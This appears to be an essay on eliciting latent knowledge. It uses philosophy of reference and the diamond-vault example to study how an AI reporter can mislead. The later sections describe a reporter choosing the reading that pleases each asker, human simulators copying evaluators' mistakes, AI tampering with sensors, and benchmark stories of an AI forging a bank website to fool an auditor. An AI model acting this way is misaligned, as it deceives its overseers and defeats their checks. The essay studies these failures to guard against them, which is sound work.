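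The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew the more drastic conclusion that "mass" refers to different things in Newton's theory and in Einstein's. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that whether the referent changes depends on how closely packed the possible referents are. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 g and each coin weighs about 5 g. We conclude that there are ten coins, because there can't be 10.2 coins. Similarly, a word can keep its referent when people's beliefs about it are slightly wrong, as long as no better candidate is nearby.

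Norton's point explains how an AI with a better theory of carbon could still be talking about the owner's diamonds. It doesn't help when two candidates fit equally well, a case more like a bag that weighs 52.5 g.

### The wider kind, and the case of jade

Perhaps "diamond" covers both kinds of stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "uncle" applies to mothers' brothers and to fathers' brothers without being ambiguous. The word leaves open which parent is involved. If "diamond" works the same way, "there is a diamond in the vault" is true when the vault holds a stone of either kind.

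This account can't cover every case where two things fill a role. The wider kind "Ant A or Ant B" isn't an ant, so it can't be what Fred named. If "mass" covered both relativistic quantities, a moving body would have two masses at once. The account works better for kinds of stuff, but even there it may conflict with the role. For example, if people believe that all diamonds share one inner structure, A and B each fit that belief, but the two combined don't.

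"Jade" now covers two minerals: nephrite, a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, and jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Chinese craftsmen carved nephrite for thousands of years. Jadeite from Burma became common in China only in the eighteenth century, and in 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour identified it as a separate mineral.

Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), argues that speakers recognized jadeite as a different stone but came to count it as jade anyway. He concludes that their earlier usage had left the question open, so they decided, rather than discovered, that jadeite was jade. Ian Hacking disagrees in *The Contingencies of Ambiguity* (2007). He stresses the accidents through which one word came to cover two minerals, and doubts that the story supports a general lesson about words for kinds.

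Suppose someone in 1790 had asked a well-informed reporter whether a bowl of the new stone was jade. If the word already covered both minerals, the answer was "yes", and if it meant only nephrite, "no". If LaPorte is right, neither answer was correct yet. Whichever view is right, the reporter could have said, "It looks much like the stone your carvers have always used, but it's a different mineral." Whoever wanted the bowl could then have decided whether the difference mattered.

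### A vault with two kinds of stone

The predictor will usually be uncertain about what is in the vault, and this uncertainty is easy to confuse with the uncertainty about what "diamond" refers to. Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance that the vault contains a stone of kind A, a 60% chance that it contains one of kind B, and a 55% chance that it contains both. These figures determine the rest:

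| Kinds in the vault | Probability | "There is a diamond in the vault" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.55 | true on both readings |
| Only A | 0.35 | true on one reading, false on the other |
| Only B | 0.05 | true on one reading, false on the other |
| Neither | 0.05 | false on both readings |

By Field's rule, the sentence is true with probability 0.55, false with probability 0.05, and neither with probability 0.40. If "diamond" names the wider kind, its probability of being true is 0.95, since one stone of either kind is enough. If the word names nothing, the probability is 0.

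A reporter that had to give the owner a single number might average the two readings and tell her there is a 75% chance of a diamond, since (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. This isn't the probability of anything she might want to know. The average counts each case with only one kind of stone as half a success, so it equals the 0.55 chance of both kinds plus half the 0.40 chance of only one. It also doesn't show how the two stones are related, because with the same 90% and 60%, the chance that both are there could be anything from 50% to 60%, and the average would still be 75%.

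A more extreme pair of cases shows why this matters. In one vault, there is certainly a stone of kind A and certainly none of kind B. In another, a thief has tossed a coin to decide whether to take both stones or leave both. Averaged over the two meanings of "diamond", the probability that the vault contains a diamond is 50% in each case. The owner can settle the matter in the second vault by opening the door. In the first, there is nothing left to find out about the stones, and she would learn more by asking what the reporter means by "diamond".

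Field's rule gives the sentence "there is a diamond in the vault or there isn't" a probability of 1, because one half or the other is true on each reading. But the first half has probability 0.55 and the second has probability 0.05. Oddly, in the remaining 40% of cases, the whole sentence is true on every reading though neither half is.

Field's rule keeps ordinary logic by giving up the principle that an "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is true. Anyone who holds that principle will count this against the rule. In practice, the owner may take "it's there or it isn't" to mean that one of the two answers is correct. The sentence is true, but a reporter that asserts it still has to tell her that the word has two readings.

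Identity sentences are harder for Field's rule to handle. "Charley is Ant A" is true if "Charley" refers to Ant A and false if it refers to Ant B, so the rule makes it neither true nor false. Frost-Arnold and Beebe note that it seems plainly false. If neither "Charley is Ant A" nor "Charley is Ant B" is false, we can validly infer from them that Ant A is Ant B, which is false. They mention a repair, which makes an identity sentence false when exactly one of its two names has several referents. A reporter could avoid the dispute by telling Fred that he has two big ants.

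### Camp's objection to judging confused speech

Camp (2002) denies that confusion is a kind of ambiguity. In his view, what a confused person says is neither true nor false, even "Charley is an ant", which Field's rule counts as true. He thinks the person can still reason validly.

MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, sets out Camp's argument in three steps:

1. If we assign truth values to Fred's claims in the usual ways, his arguments will turn out to be invalid or weak.
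2. We owe a confused person the charity of treating his arguments as good ones when they would be good without the confusion.
3. So we shouldn't assign truth values to his claims.

An example from Frost-Arnold and Beebe illustrates Camp's worry. Yesterday Ant A ate only a grape and Ant B ate only a raisin, and Fred saw both meals. He says that Charley ate a grape and that Charley ate a raisin, and concludes that Charley ate both. If each use of the name refers to whichever ant he was watching, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. On that reading, Fred has committed the fallacy of equivocation, in which a word changes meaning partway through an argument. That seems unfair to Fred, who believes he has been talking about one ant all along.

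Camp's first step is less convincing as an objection to Field. Since "Charley" refers to one ant throughout each reading, neither of Fred's premises is true on both readings, and his argument doesn't lead from truths to a falsehood. In general, if the premises of a valid argument are true on every reading, so is its conclusion. Camp's worry is stronger for arguments from evidence. If Fred thinks he has seen Charley climb the glass twenty times, he will expect to see it again, but on each reading only some of those sightings were of Charley.

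MacFarlane mainly attacks the second step, arguing that we can excuse Fred for using a bad argument without pretending that the argument is good. He agrees that Fred isn't equivocating, but for a psychological reason. Fred has one mental "file folder" for Charley, which receives information about two ants, whereas someone who equivocates has two folders and misfiles things.

Camp also thinks a standard for good reasoning has to be one the reasoner would care about. On this view, Fred has no reason to care about a standard that mentions each ant, because he can't tell the ants apart. MacFarlane replies that even a confused person has reason to care about the objects that really exist. The vault's owner would certainly have reason to care if one kind of stone held its price and the other didn't.

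Camp's own proposal is to replace truth values with advice. Imagine two advisers, Sam and Sal, who have studied the colony thoroughly. Sam takes "Charley" to mean Ant A, and Sal takes it to mean Ant B. For each simple sentence, Camp combines their opinions into one of four values:

| Value | What the advisers say |
| --- | --- |
| Y | at least one says yes, and neither says no |
| N | at least one says no, and neither says yes |
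| Y&N | one says yes and the other says no |
| ? | neither gives an opinion |

Camp then computes the values of longer sentences from the values of their parts. MacFarlane finds a flaw in this method, which also appears in the vault example. Suppose a stone of kind A is on the pedestal and one of kind B is in a robber's pack. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is in the pack" each get the value Y&N. So does "the diamond is on the pedestal and in the pack", although both advisers would reject it. In Camp's logic, the inference from "the diamond is on the pedestal or in the pack" and "it isn't on the pedestal" to "it is in the pack" is also invalid.

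MacFarlane suggests keeping the two perspectives separate. Fred refers to Ant A from one perspective and Ant B from the other, and an "and" sentence is true from a perspective if both of its parts are. An argument is valid if it preserves truth from every perspective. This removes the anomaly, keeps all of ordinary logic, and still lets Camp deny that Fred's claims are simply true or false. MacFarlane offers it tentatively, because he would still have to explain what it is for a claim to be true from a perspective and why Fred should care.

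The lesson for a reporter is to evaluate the whole question on one reading, then on the other, and compare the results only at the end. Camp also seems right that a confused person needs advice more than a verdict such as "neither". But Sam and Sal only help us assess Fred's reasoning, and nobody in the story tells him about the second ant. A reporter can tell the owner that there are two kinds of stone, and she can then ask her questions without confusing the two.

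### A procedure for replying

A reporter could deal with a doubly filled role as follows:

1. List the readings that people's use of the word leaves open, without regard to which answer each would give.
2. If the conversation clearly settles which reading the asker intends, use that one.
3. Otherwise, answer the whole question on each reading.
4. If the answers agree, give that answer plainly.
5. If they differ, say that there are two things and answer for each. If that would take too long, describe the difference and ask which one matters.

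Step 2 handles most everyday ambiguity. Frost-Arnold's *Free Logic* (2024) uses the example of "Paris", which can mean the French capital or a small town in Texas. If a speaker says she saw the *Mona Lisa* there, she probably means the capital. If she says she saw the Eiffel Tower, we can't be as sure, because the Texan town has its own. So a clue helps only if it fits one reading better than the other.

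There may be no such clue for a word like "Charley". Kitcher's idea, which helped with Priestley's "dephlogisticated air", was that each use of a word refers to whatever the speaker mainly intends to pick out. Frost-Arnold and Beebe report objections from Stathis Psillos and Christina McLeish, who argue that speakers often have no such main intention. The owner has never distinguished A from B, so unless she is pointing at a particular stone, the reporter will usually have to go to step 3.

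Step 4 matters because a reporter that constantly warned about harmless ambiguities would be tiresome. Biologists have split "warm-blooded" into three concepts, which concern an animal's source of energy, the speed of its metabolism and the steadiness of its temperature. Frost-Arnold observes that many things meet either all of the conditions or none. A horse meets all three, so "yes" is enough when someone asks whether it is warm-blooded.

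Step 4 is easy to get wrong when the predictor is uncertain. Suppose each kind of stone has an independent 70% chance of being present. The reporter's best guess is "yes" on each reading, but the chance that "yes" is true on both is only 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The reporter therefore has to estimate the chance that the answer is true on both readings, not just check whether its two best guesses agree. With the figures from the table, it could report to the owner a 90% chance of one kind of stone, a 60% chance of the other, and a 55% chance of both.

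In step 5, "a stone of kind A" would mean nothing to the owner. The reporter has to describe the difference in terms she understands, such as "one of them will turn cloudy in about ten years". If the reporter can't explain the difference, it may still be able to describe some of the effects. Answering for each reading also becomes impractical when several words in a question have two fillers. Five such words give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and asking her what she wants to do with the answer is then likely to be quicker.

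A planner that filters actions can't ask which reading is meant, but it can use the cautious rule for an empty role and accept only plans that get "yes" on both readings.

### Mined and laboratory-grown diamonds

Jewellers already have to follow a rule much like step 5. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes guides on which jewellery claims it considers unfair or deceptive. These guides used to define a diamond as a natural mineral. The FTC dropped the word "natural" in 2018 because laboratories can now grow stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones. The guides now define a diamond as crystallized carbon with a certain hardness, density and refractive index, so a laboratory-grown stone can meet the definition.

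This revision in effect drops the clause about forming underground from the five-clause role of "diamond". In its 2018 guides, the FTC still tells sellers of grown stones to accompany the word "diamond" with an equally conspicuous qualifier, such as "laboratory-grown" or "laboratory-created".

The definition and the qualifier do different jobs. If a seller calls a grown stone "a diamond", the description fits the FTC's own definition, but a buyer who assumes that diamonds come out of the ground will form a false belief about its origin. The same could happen in the vault. Even if the wider-kind account is correct and "yes" is true, the owner may be thinking of only one kind of stone. (A glass imitation is a separate problem, because it doesn't meet the definition.)

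The FTC's rule is also lopsided, since sellers of mined diamonds don't have to call them "mined". This makes sense as long as buyers assume an unqualified "diamond" is mined, but would make less sense if most came to expect grown stones. So the reporter needs to know what the asker will assume as well as which readings usage allows. An engineer choosing a drill bit, for example, will normally need only a plain "yes".

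### Counting the diamonds

Counting questions reveal a flaw in the procedure. Suppose the vault contains three stones of kind A and two of kind B, and all five look alike to the owner.

| Question | Reading A | Reading B | Wider kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many diamonds are there? | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Are there at least two? | yes | yes | yes |
| Are there more than two? | yes | no | yes |
| Are there exactly five? | no | no | yes |
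| Are all diamonds of one kind? | yes | yes | no |

If A and B are the only readings, the procedure works for the first three questions. The reporter can say that there are three stones of one kind and two of the other, so the owner has at least two diamonds either way, and whether she has more depends on which kind she means. Averaging the two counts would give 2.5, which is wrong on both readings.

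The question "Are there exactly five?" causes the first problem. The answer is "no" on both readings, so under step 4 the reporter says "no". But the owner can see five sparkling stones, and she will probably conclude that some are fakes. If she asks whether all diamonds are of one kind, the procedure makes the reporter answer "yes". That is true on each reading, because each reading picks out one kind, but it hides what she needs to know, which is that her stones are of two kinds.

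We can fix both answers by adding the wider kind to the list of readings. The last two questions have different answers on this reading than on A and B, so the reporter has to explain that there are two kinds of stone. The extra reading doesn't change the earlier probabilities, because "There is a diamond in the vault" is still true on every reading only if both kinds are present, and false on every reading only if neither is.

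But this remedy doesn't work for "Charley", since no wider ant covers both big ones. If Fred asks how many ants are called Charley, the answer is "one" on each reading. So the reporter also needs a rule to mention both candidates, even if the readings agree, whenever a question is about how many things a word names or whether two things are the same.

The opposite mistake, taking one thing for two, is less of a problem. If the owner sees the same stone through two cameras, she may think she has two diamonds. Radulescu (2026) distinguishes this mistake from taking two things for one, which may impair a speaker's ability to refer to either. He defends the intuitive view that taking one thing for two doesn't prevent the speaker from referring, because everything she thinks and says still traces back to a single thing. The reporter can answer, "There is one stone, and both cameras show it."

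### When the reading shifts between questions

So far, the reporter has answered each question separately. Suppose that A is the mined kind and B is the grown kind, and that the owner doesn't know that grown diamonds exist. The vault contains one grown stone. Her mined stone is in a robber's pack. She asks two questions:

- Is the diamond in the vault? On the grown reading, the answer is "yes".
- Did the diamond form deep underground? On the mined reading, the answer is "yes".

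The owner concludes that a stone from deep underground is in her vault, which is false on both readings. Her reasoning is the same as Fred's argument about the grape and the raisin, but now the reporter is responsible for the mistake. She has only one mental folder for her diamond, and the reporter has put facts about two stones into it.

Keeping to one reading throughout the conversation is a simple remedy that makes the owner's beliefs consistent, but they can still be false. If the reporter chose the grown reading, it would tell her that the diamond is in the vault and didn't form underground. She might then conclude that a jeweller, rather than a robber, had cheated her.

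The procedure does better because the answers to both of her questions differ under the two readings. The reporter would have to mention the second stone as soon as she asked whether the diamond was in the vault. It could say, "There is a laboratory-grown diamond in the vault, but the mined one is in a robber's pack." After that, it can use the longer name for each stone, and she can keep a folder for each.

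The plain answers from step 4 are safe to combine. Each is true on every reading, so whatever she validly infers from them is also true on every reading. This fails if the list of readings was incomplete. If the predictor later discovers a third kind of stone that fits the role, the reporter has to check its old answers against the new reading and correct those that no longer hold. An answer given under a single reading is riskier from the start, so the reporter should state the reading in the answer.

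### A reporter that picks the pleasing reading

Some philosophers have proposed a more generous rule than Field's, under which a sentence is true if it is true on at least one reading. Frost-Arnold and Beebe discuss two versions. McLeish's version counts a sentence as false only if it is false on every reading. The version that David Lewis and Graham Priest describe counts a sentence as false if it is false on at least one reading, so a sentence can be both true and false. This version makes good sense of the reply "Well, yes and no." But on either version, a sentence and its denial can both be true.

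That would be a bad rule for training a reporter. If people reward any answer that is true on at least one reading, then when exactly one kind of stone is in the vault, the reporter earns full marks for either "yes" or "no". It can tell the owner, who is hoping for good news, that the diamond is safe, and tell a rival who claims the diamond as his own that it isn't there. Someone checking these answers one at a time wouldn't find a false one.

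With the earlier probabilities, the reporter has this freedom in 40% of cases. It can say "yes" truthfully in the generous sense 95% of the time, and "no" 45% of the time. If the owner asks five independent questions, each with a 40% chance of a split, the reporter has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of being able to choose at least one answer to suit her. Field's rule removes the reward for this, because a plain "yes" isn't true when the readings disagree.

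People could look for such a reporter by asking the same question on behalf of someone who hopes for the opposite answer. If the reading changes when only the asker's hopes have changed, the reporter is choosing it to please the asker. People could also make the reporter commit to a reading before it can access the predictor's conclusions about the vault, as step 1 is meant to ensure.

Committing to a reading in advance doesn't completely solve the problem. Stones of kind A are more likely to be in the vault than stones of kind B, so a reporter could always choose reading A without looking inside first, and say "yes" 90% of the time instead of 60%. It would make the same choice for every asker, so the test with opposite hopes might not expose it. If the reporter has to answer for both kinds whenever they differ, it can't exploit the choice of reading, although it can still decide which stone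 to mention first.

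## The fake that passes every test

In the last vault, two kinds of stone fitted everything people believe about diamonds. An imitation fits only some of those beliefs, which causes trouble if they are the only ones people can check. Suppose a thief takes the owner's diamond and leaves a stone that looks the same and passes every test she can run. The predictor has worked out what he did. The owner asks whether there is a diamond in the vault.

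### Three readings of the role

The observable part of a role consists of the clauses that the asker's senses, sensors and tests can check. For "diamond", it might include sparkling, scratching glass and passing a jeweller's tester. The owner's question could carry any of three roles:

- On the observable reading, a diamond is anything that satisfies the observable part.
- On the composition reading, a diamond is a crystal of carbon, because that structure explains why ordinary diamonds sparkle, scratch glass and pass the tester.
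- On the history reading, the diamond is the particular crystal of carbon that the owner put on the pedestal.

| What is on the pedestal | Observable | Composition | History |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner's stone | yes | yes | yes |
| Another real diamond | yes | yes | no |
| A perfect imitation | yes | no | no |
| The owner's stone, under a film that makes it fail every test | no | yes | yes |

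On the observable reading, the thief has left the owner a diamond, so the correct answer is "yes". On the composition reading, the answer is "no". On the history reading, the answer would be "no" even if the thief had left a real diamond of the same size and quality. The last row shows that the observable reading can also exclude a real diamond.

The history reading makes sense only for "the diamond". If the general word "diamond" meant the stone that this owner put on her pedestal, nobody else could own one.

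### What the owner is asking

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, but Putnam thought that it isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. His reason was that people on Earth used "water" for the liquid around them and for anything else of the same kind, and that a liquid's inner structure determines its kind, whether or not anyone knows that structure.

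Fool's gold, or iron pyrite, is a more familiar case. It is yellow and shiny, and prospectors have often mistaken it for gold. If an assayer tells a prospector that his nuggets consist of iron and sulphur, the prospector admits that he was wrong rather than insisting that some gold must consist of iron and sulphur. Putnam drew the same conclusion about a metal that isn't gold but would have passed every test available to Archimedes. Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, even though nobody could have corrected him for about two thousand years.

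We can apply the same test to the owner. If she learned that the stone on her pedestal wasn't carbon, she would probably say that it wasn't a diamond after all. If she had meant only that something on the pedestal sparkles and passes her tests, the news wouldn't contradict anything she believed. She would also refuse to swap her diamond for an imitation, even with a guarantee that nobody would ever notice. So I think her question has at least the composition reading.

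Someone who dresses film sets and asks for "a diamond" may be happy with anything that sparkles on camera. Composition doesn't always settle what we call a thing either, because how it came about and what people want it for can also matter. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected to Putnam that if someone dumps tea into a reservoir to purify it, what comes out of the tap is still water, while a chemically identical cup made by dipping a tea bag in water is tea.

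The wording of a question helps show whether history matters. If the question is "Is there a diamond in the vault?", any real diamond there makes the answer yes. The question in the original SmartVault example was "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and "the" and "still" suggest a particular stone that has been there all along. If a thief swapped it for another real diamond, a plain "yes" would mislead an owner who had inherited the first one from her grandmother. The reporter could tell her, "There is a real diamond on the pedestal, but it isn't the one you put there."

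### Meaning more than one can check

On Lewis's account, the owner can mean something she has no way of checking, because the old words that define a new one don't have to describe anything observable. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he says he doesn't know of any part of our language reserved for reporting observations. "Carbon" and "explains" can therefore help define "diamond", even for someone who couldn't detect carbon.

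Lewis also warns that interpreting theoretical terms in a purely observational language would probably yield several realizations. In the theft example, the stone on the pedestal and the stone in the thief's pack both satisfy the observable reading of "the diamond", so "Where is the diamond?" no longer has a single answer. The owner also seems to have one more diamond than before the theft. On the composition reading, only the stone in the pack is the diamond.

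Lewis defends his view against a proof by John Winnie that a scientific theory can't have just one realization. Winnie's proof keeps the meaning of a phrase such as "is bigger than" fixed for observable things but lets it vary for theoretical ones. Lewis sees no reason to let it vary.

A reporter could also abuse this freedom. We say that a wall consists of bricks, which we can see, and that a crystal consists of carbon atoms, which we can't. A reporter could use "consists of" normally for walls but stretch it for atoms, so that the imitation also "consists of carbon". Nobody could detect this by checking what it says about walls, but it would no longer be answering the owner's question.

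### The reading that a human simulator adopts

A human simulator bases its answer on the actions and the footage, which we called *o*. If the footage is the same for the diamond and the imitation, and people can't tell from the actions that a swap took place, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases. In effect, it uses the observable reading, so its "yes" is a good guide to whether people would think there is a diamond, but not to whether there is one.

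The human simulator uses a narrow version of that reading, because its answers depend on what people have observed and not on everything they could observe. Suppose the thief leaves the pedestal bare and makes the camera show an old picture. The owner could discover this by walking in and reaching for the stone, so nothing on the pedestal satisfies even the observable part of the role. The human simulator still answers "yes" because the footage looks right.

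When someone watches the footage and says there is a diamond, she is guessing what is in the room, and she will withdraw her guess if she learns that the diamond was stolen. The human simulator copies her guess, but it will copy her change of mind only once the footage shows evidence of the theft.

### Why labels don't separate the diamond from the fake

Suppose, then, that people want a reporter that follows the composition reading. They will have trouble training it, for the following reason:

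1. Each training label depends only on what people can observe and understand about the case.
2. The imitation matches the diamond in everything that people can observe and understand.
3. So people give a case with the imitation the same label that they would give it with the diamond.
4. A reporter for "diamond" and a reporter for "diamond or perfect imitation" disagree only about cases with the imitation.
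5. So no label favors the reporter for "diamond".

Write *d* for the reporter that tracks diamonds and *e* for the one that tracks diamonds or perfect imitations. If the training cases contain no perfect imitations, then

P(*d* | labels) / P(*e* | labels) = P(*d*) / P(*e*),

because each reporter predicts every label equally well. A million labels would leave the odds exactly where they started. If some of the training cases do contain imitations that nobody noticed, the labels favor *e*.

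Reporter *e* uses the predictor's variables, so it would output "no" if the pedestal were bare and the camera showed an old picture. It therefore isn't the human simulator, so ruling out the human simulator wouldn't ensure that the reporter tracks diamonds.

Asking "Is the stone carbon?" instead doesn't help. The labels for this question also depend on what people can observe, so the same argument applies to "carbon" and "carbon or something that passes for it". Adding composition to the role changes which answer is true, but it gives the trainers no new evidence.

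### Moissanite and the thermal tester

The history of moissanite, an imitation diamond, shows that the argument depends on which tests people have. Moissanite is silicon carbide. It is named after the French chemist Henri Moissan, who found crystals of it in 1893 in rock from a meteorite crater in Arizona and at first took them for diamonds.

When laboratory-made moissanite reached jewellers in the 1990s, many of them relied on thermal testers, which measure how fast a stone draws heat from a heated tip. Diamond conducts heat hundreds of times better than cubic zirconia, the usual imitation at the time, so the test separated the two easily. But moissanite conducts heat well enough to register as diamond on many of these testers.

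Suppose people label 1,000 stones using only a thermal tester. The stones are 900 diamonds, 80 pieces of cubic zirconia and 20 pieces of moissanite, and the tester wrongly passes all the moissanite. Training then favors a reporter that tracks whether a stone conducts heat well, because it matches every label, while a reporter that tracks carbon crystals differs from 20 of them.

Jewellers have better tests. Unlike diamond, moissanite splits light into two rays, so the edges of its facets can look double through a magnifying glass. Many pieces of moissanite also conduct electricity slightly, which most diamonds don't. If people relabel the stones with these tests and catch all the moissanite, the reporter that tracks carbon makes no mistakes and the one that tracks heat makes 20.

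So moissanite was a good imitation only for people with a single instrument. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains how an imitation could pass every test when a capable AI chooses the actions. The AI may have tampered with the sensors that record a test's result, in a way that no sequence of actions would repair. It may also have tampered with the equipment for carrying out the test, so that people see something quite different from the experiment they think they are running.

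Even when none of people's tests can tell the stones apart, a predictor can have a difference to report if it tracks the difference's other effects. A hot enough fire would burn up a diamond but leave moissanite largely intact, and the real diamond may turn up in another country. If the difference never affected anything the predictor had to predict, its model might not represent it, and then even a direct translator couldn't tell the owner which stone she had.

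### A theorem about training on answers

Friedl and colleagues prove a more general version of the argument about labels. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node, one for the agent's decisions, such as its answers, and one for what training rewards.

In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences the reports, but the developers have no measurement of it, so the reward can't depend on it directly. In the vault example, the kind of stone on the pedestal corresponds to sunshine.

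People may lack access to a variable even when they have all the data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator a camera picture and the raw output of a laser scanner. She has the same data as the drone but can't interpret the scanner's points, so the drone may be able to work out much more about the shapes of nearby objects than she can. An imitation could likewise be indistinguishable from the real thing to people who had the evidence against it on their screens but couldn't interpret it.

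The theorem uses the following terms:

- A distribution is one way the environment might behave. In one, the wind gauge works. In another, it has jammed. *S* is the set of distributions available for training.
- An agent is robustly capable on *S* if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward on every distribution in *S*.
- The evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
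- An evaluation simulator always gives the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator is a person, it is a human simulator.
- A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either.

Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on *S* but makes mistakes on some distribution outside it. Suppose also the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on *S*. According to the theorem, the strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

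To prove this, let *U* reward the answer most likely to be true given what the agent observes, and let *Ũ* reward agreement with the evaluator.

1. On *S*, the evaluator is always right, so *U* and *Ũ* reward the same answers.
2. An agent that maximizes *Ũ* everywhere therefore also earns the highest possible *U* on *S*.
3. On some distribution outside *S*, the evaluator is wrong about something. The agent repeats the mistake, which earns 1 under *Ũ* and 0 under *U*.
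4. Since the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on *S*, it may produce this one.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. If training might produce any agent that does well in training, and one of those agents is an evaluation simulator, then training might produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, but it is useful because it identifies the assumption a solution has to violate.

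Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator that makes mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict the mistakes, then under further technical conditions every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The stones labelled with a thermal tester are an example, because the tester's mistakes follow a simple rule and an agent can earn full marks only by repeating them.

### What the theorem assumes

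It does no harm here to assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers to exactly one of them. The AI's model contains a variable for whether the stone is carbon, and if the question is about what the stone is made of, it refers to that variable.

The assumption that the evaluator makes some mistakes depends on the reading of "diamond". If the thief leaves a perfect imitation and the evaluator accepts "yes", she is wrong on the composition reading but right on the observable reading. If the only hard cases were perfect imitations and the owner meant the observable reading, the evaluator would make no mistakes and the evaluation simulator would be truthful. The simulator is untruthful because people mean more by "diamond" than they can check.

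Indifference is the assumption that developers can do most about. A training strategy isn't indifferent if developers have good reason to expect it to favor honest agents, perhaps because honest agents are simpler. Christiano and colleagues doubt that simplicity will favor the direct translator once the predictor is large. Developers could instead let the feedback depend on what happens inside the network as well as on its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work, and their theorem doesn't rule it out.

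Developers who look inside a network still need a way to tell which numbers indicate a diamond. They can print every number, but they may understand those numbers no better than the drone's operator understands her laser points.

### When every sample was an imitation

In the example so far, people have handled plenty of real diamonds, and the imitation is an exception. Now suppose that every stone anyone has ever called a diamond is silicon carbide. People believe diamonds are pure carbon because an early chemist made a mistake that everyone repeated. Crystals of pure carbon do exist, but only deep underground, where nobody has ever seen one.

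The samples and the description now pick out different things. If "diamond" means whatever the samples are made of, diamonds are silicon carbide and people are wrong about their chemistry. If it means whatever fits the description, diamonds are the unseen carbon crystals, and nobody has ever owned one.

Putnam discussed a similar case in which every cat that has ever existed is a robot controlled from Mars. He thought we should say that cats had turned out to be robots, not that there had never been any cats. By the same reasoning, diamonds would have turned out to be silicon carbide.

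This seems right if the description matters much less than the samples. We can use the five-clause role of "diamond" to see how much depends on that condition. Silicon carbide cuts glass and sparkles, so it scores 4 out of 10. The unseen carbon crystals satisfy every clause except "never changes", so they score 9. Now add a sixth clause, "is the same kind of stuff as the stones people call diamonds", with weight *w*. Silicon carbide then scores (4 + *w*) / (10 + *w*), and the carbon crystals score 9 / (10 + *w*).

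| Weight of the samples, *w* | Silicon carbide | Unseen carbon crystals | Filler at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 82% | carbon crystals |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | none |
| 20 | 80% | 30% | silicon carbide |

At an 80% threshold, nothing fills the role if *w* is above 1.25 and below 20. Putnam's verdict requires the samples to count for at least twice as much as the other five clauses together. At a 60% threshold, with *w* at 5, two things fill the role.

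The owner's usage may never have settled these numbers, but the reporter can still help her by saying, "Your stone is still on the pedestal. It is silicon carbide, not pure carbon, and so is every other stone that people have called a diamond." This is true however the word "diamond" gets its reference. She also learns that nobody has cheated her in particular, which she would not learn from a plain "no."

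The case also affects training, because people will have labelled silicon carbide as diamond every time. If the samples fix what "diamond" names, those labels are correct, and a reporter that tracks silicon carbide is truthful. If the description fixes it, every "yes" in the training data is a mistake that an agent can learn to predict, and robustly capable agents will repeat it. The labels and the network are the same either way, so nobody could tell from them alone whether training had produced a truthful reporter.

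A smaller version of this could easily happen. Suppose a dishonest jeweller sold the owner moissanite on the first day, while everyone else's diamonds are real. She uses the word "diamond" as other people do and relies on experts to identify the stones, so her stone isn't a diamond. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. But if people train the reporter only on footage from her vault, every "yes" label they give it is wrong. To avoid this, they would need labelled examples from outside the vault.

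### A benchmark for faked measurements

The argument about labels leaves open whether the predictor's internal activity can help separate real diamonds from fakes. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments on this. Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate a good outcome that hasn't happened.

One of their four datasets is a small version of the vault, written in the programming language Python. The vault is a list that starts with a `Diamond` object in it. A protector and a robber each carry out a few actions, and the program then takes three measurements:

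- the greatest shine of anything in the vault
- the greatest hardness of anything in the vault
- whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents.

In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has also changed the code that measures shine and the code that prints the contents. All three measurements come out positive, though there is no diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the diamond is there.

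The benchmark counts the diamond as safe if any `Diamond` object is in the list at the end, so it uses the composition reading. If the robber had swapped the original for another `Diamond` object, the correct answer would still be "safe".

Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples, which contain no tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. In another 35%, all three measurements are negative, and in the other 15%, the measurements disagree. The detection techniques can use the measurements, but not the truth about the untrusted examples.

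The other three datasets have the same structure. The numbers of fakes in this table follow from the shares that Roger and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Real outcome | Measurements | Fakes in training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vault | a `Diamond` object remains | shine, hardness, printed name | 2,000 | four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Stories | an AI reaches its profit target | bank's website, call to the bank, transactions | about 500 | three techniques beat them |
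| Edited texts | a text meets a certain condition | emotion, predictions, film references | about 100 | two techniques beat them |
| Programs | a program is correct | its test cases | about 5,100 | no technique beats them |

The stories come closest to a plan that an AI might propose. In some, the AI earns the money, while in others it forges the bank's website to fool an auditor. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories and also labeled what the auditor would find and whether the AI would really reach its target, so the "true" answers in this dataset are another model's output.

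### Learning from tampering that fails

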